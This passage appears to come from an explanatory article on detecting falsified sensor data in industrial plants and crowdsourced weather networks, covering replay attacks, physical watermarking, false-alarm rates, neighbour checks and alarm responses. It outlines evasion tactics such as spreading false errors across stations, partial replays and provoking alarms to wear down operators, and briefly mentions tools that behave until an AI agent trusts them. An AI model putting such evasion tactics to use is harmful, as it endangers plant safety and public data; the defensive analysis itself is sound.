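| Slow drift with gaps in the data | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classical methods look much better partly because four of them were tested and only two neural ones, so the classical family had more chances to include a good detector. The drop in the fourth row is a reason not to rely on simulators. The first row doesn't contradict the proof about coordinated false data in electricity grids, because Blakely's temperature changes only had to look plausible. They didn't have to satisfy the detector's model exactly, and they weren't adapted to any detector. Every detector had also trained on the unaltered version of the same period, so the test doesn't show how well they would work on next year's data.

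Good detectors can miss some kinds of anomaly. One classical detector, which scored how quickly readings change, couldn't distinguish a constant offset from normal data at all. It rated a sensor stuck at an extreme value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because healthy sensors are always slightly noisy. Detectors that looked at the level of the reading found the stuck sensor easily, so it helps to run detectors that measure different things.

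### Replay and secret test signals

None of the 11 detectors caught the replay, because replayed readings are normal readings from an earlier time. The best-known replay attack is Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered at Iranian nuclear facilities in 2010. Erba and colleagues recount that it changed the speed of uranium centrifuges and falsified the readings to hide this. It had recorded readings during normal operation and played them back during the attack. A replay attack requires no detailed knowledge of the plant, according to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020).

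Replaying only some of the sensors is riskier for the attacker, because the replayed readings may contradict the live ones. On BATADAL, the autoencoder detector flagged more readings than before unless the attacker replayed at least 40 of the 43 sensors. But on WADI, replaying a few well-chosen sensors reduced detection, so a defender can't count on such contradictions.

A controller can check that readings are live by adding a small, secret random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands. For example, it might open a valve slightly more or less than necessary. It then looks for the signal's effect in the readings, as *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains. Recorded readings contain the response to an earlier signal instead.

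Suppose the controller randomly adds w = +a or −a to each command, which changes the next reading by b·w, and the reading also has random noise with standard deviation σ. The controller multiplies each residual by the w it has just used and averages the results. For live readings the average is close to ba². For a replay it is close to zero, since the old response is as likely to have the opposite sign as the same one. The uncertainty in the average is about aσ/√n after n readings, so the gap between the two cases, measured in units of that uncertainty, is

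(ba/σ) × √n

If the watermark's effect is a fifth of the noise, the gap between the two averages after 900 readings is 0.2 × √900 = 6 standard errors. With a threshold halfway between them, the controller is wrong about once in a thousand checks in either direction. At one reading per second, the check takes 15 minutes, or an hour if the watermark is half as strong.

The watermark constantly moves the valve away from its best setting. Researchers therefore judge a watermark by both its detection rate and how much it reduces control performance, as in *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024). *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) calculates the best compromise while learning how the plant behaves. Adding the signal only at intervals also reduces the loss of performance, but leaves periods without a check.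 Signed timestamps would reveal old readings without disturbing the plant, but much industrial equipment is decades old and can't sign its readings.

A watermark does not expose an attacker who subtracts only the effect of his own interference from the live sensor readings, because the readings still contain the response to the watermark. The attacker needs an accurate model of the plant and control of both the commands and the relevant sensors. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) studies such covert attacks, with PASAD as the detector.

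### Why most alarms are false

Imagine a detector that checks one reading a minute and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it produces about 526 false alarms. If there are two real attacks that year and the detector catches both, counting one alarm for each, the share of alarms that are real is

2 / (2 + 526) ≈ 0.4%

That is fewer than 1 in 200. A perfect detection rate does not help, because there are so many more normal minutes than attacks.

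This problem is hard to see in test recordings because they contain so many attacks. *SRLR* (2025) reports that about 12.14% of the 449,919 readings in the SWaT test data come from attacks. On that data, the same detector would flag about 54,600 attack readings and 395 normal ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be correct. PASAD, at the threshold Erba and Tippenhauer used, wrongly flagged 9% of normal readings. At one reading a second, that would be almost 7,800 false alarms a day.

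Waiting for two alarms in a row may prevent few false alarms, because errors usually have causes that last for more than one reading, such as a worn pump or an unusual operating mode. If errors at successive readings were independent, the chance of two together would be 0.001², or one in a million, and the imaginary detector would have about one false alarm every two years. Suppose instead that the detector still flags 0.1% of normal readings, but after each false alarm there is a 90% chance that the next reading causes another. The 526 flagged readings then form about 53 episodes with an average length of ten minutes. Waiting for a second alarm removes only the episodes that last one reading and leaves about 47.

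In the live test on WADI, the detector raised two false alarms in seven hours without an attack, and each lasted ten minutes, or 60 consecutive readings. This detector averages the last five minutes of readings, which by itself makes successive decisions similar. To filter out the false alarms, an operator would have had to ignore anything lasting ten minutes or less. Only one of the five manipulations in the test lasted longer than that.

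A second detector that uses different data can help more than running the first one again, if the two are rarely wrong for the same reason. This has to be measured on the plant.

### Checking a weather station against its neighbours

Weather services can check a station against other stations nearby. The usual procedure is to estimate what the station should read from its neighbours alone, then compare this with what it does read:

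|reading − estimate from neighbours| / expected difference > limit

If neighbouring temperatures normally differ from the estimate by about 1 °C and the limit is 3 °C, a reading that is 5 °C too high fails the check, but one that is 0.5 °C too high passes. The 5 °C error is about the size of the Paris spikes.

Choosing the limit is a compromise. The table assumes that 1,000 stations report every hour and that the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

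| Limit | Good readings rejected per day | Error an attacker can add to a typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | about 1,100 | just under 2 °C |
| 3 °C | about 65 | just under 3 °C |
| 4 °C | 1 or 2 | just under 4 °C |

Real weather has more extremes than a normal distribution predicts. On a clear night, cold air can collect in a valley and make one station much colder than those on the surrounding hills. A small thunderstorm can flood one street and leave the next rain gauge dry. A strict check against neighbouring stations may reject the only reading that recorded the frost or flood, which is the one a farmer or rescue service needs most.

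BELSPO, the Belgian science policy office, notes that private stations whose owners share data online increase the number of neighbouring stations, especially in cities, where official networks have few. But many private stations are badly placed or poorly maintained. *CrowdQC+* (2021) presents software that removes faulty temperature readings from networks of tens to thousands of such stations.

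*Evaluating the reliability of Crowdsourced Weather data for urban heat assessment* (FOSS4G, 2025) reports that 277 of 465 private stations in Melbourne remained after this check. Predicted temperatures then had a typical error of 0.306, presumably in degrees Celsius, when compared with observed temperatures. The remaining stations still gave slightly warmer readings than professional ones. These figures show that the remaining data are useful, but not how many of the 188 rejected stations were accurate. Some of those may have stood in unusually hot or cool places.

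Rain is harder to check. *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Personal Weather Stations to Enable Operational Rainfall Monitoring* reports that a year of hourly rainfall from private gauges in Amsterdam was still 11.3% too low on average after four checks for typical faults. The bias fell to 0.2% when the calculation included a proxy. Counting wrong rejections requires knowing which readings were really wrong, so MET Norway (2021), the Norwegian weather service, compared its neighbour check for temperature and precipitation with a reference truth.

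Users may also receive data without any check against nearby stations. Synoptic Data supplies weather observations to other programs. According to its documentation, it removes only data that fails a range check by default. A thermometer that someone has warmed by 5 °C on a spring evening passes this check. The company's check against nearby stations is among the advanced options.

### Several false stations at once

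Neighbour checks rely on most neighbouring stations reporting correct readings. If an attacker registers more false stations in an area than there are real ones, the software may discard the correct readings, as the greenhouse controller did after someone warmed two of its three thermometers.

An attacker can also hide a large error by spreading it across neighboring stations. Suppose a row of stations is all at 18 °C, and the attacker raises seven consecutive readings by 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 °C. If the software compares each station with the average of the stations on either side, the middle one of the seven reads 22 °C against an expected 21 °C, and the other six match exactly. The false warm area peaks at 4 °C above the true temperature but produces no mismatch larger than 1 °C, and a real warm area could produce the same readings.

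Giving official stations more weight makes both attacks harder, although there may be no official station nearby. Rain gauges can also be compared with radar. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Rainfall Networks* uses a reputation system that rates each station by its past reliability, to address poor maintenance and siting. Such a rating would also reduce the influence of newly invented stations. However, a patient attacker could report honestly for months and then report false readings on the day that matters, much like the tools that work correctly until an AI agent relies on them.

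### What to do after an alarm

A detector helps only if the system responds usefully to its alarms. The system can wait, limit its action, switch to another source or ask a person. Each response has a drawback when the alarm is false, and an attacker may trigger an alarm to get that response.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker can gain by provoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and keep the last accepted value | The system misses real changes | It acts on an old value while conditions change |
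| Limit the size or speed of the action | A slower reaction to real emergencies | A weak reaction when a strong one is needed |
| Switch to another source | Usually a less accurate value | Control of the result, if he can falsify the backup |
| Ask a person | Delay and staff time | Operators who stop taking alarms seriously |

How long a system can wait depends on the process. A betting site can delay a payment for days with little harm. In the pH trial, the attacker needed only a few minutes to make the water dangerously acidic, so a ten-minute wait with the acid pump running would have been too long. A limit on how much acid the pump may add per hour would be more useful there. It works even if no alarm goes off, but it also slows the plant's response when the water really needs more acid.

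A plant can stop using a suspect sensor and instead estimate its state from the commands it has sent. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which some of them tested this and made sure that a switch caused by a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe. The estimate gets worse with time. If a pump raises a tank's level by 1 cm a minute and its flow is uncertain by 2%, the calculated level may be wrong by 1.2 cm after an hour. That error is small in a tank with 30 cm to spare, but it goes uncorrected until a sensor is trusted again.

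*Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control-room operators, reports that recovery from safety alarms is typically not automated because alarms have so many possible causes, so people are still necessary. If each of the 526 false alarms takes 15 minutes to investigate, operators will spend about 130 hours a year on them. Operators will be tempted to look less carefully and may dismiss a real alert, as one did before the near-grounding on the Great Barrier Reef.

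Provoking an alarm is much easier than avoiding one, because any absurd reading will do. Someone who controls one minor sensor could set off an alarm every night for a week and begin the real attack on the eighth night. If the operator switched off alarms from that sensor, the attacker could then use it without being detected by them. Inspecting the sensor in person takes more work the first time but may end the false alarms.

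If a system responds to anomalies automatically, an attacker may need only one absurd reading to cause harm. For example, closing a tank's inlet after every alarm prevents an overflow, but it also lets anyone who can trigger the alarm cut off the water. The designer could instead let the tank keep filling for a fixed time, at a reduced rate low enough that it cannot overflow before a person arrives.
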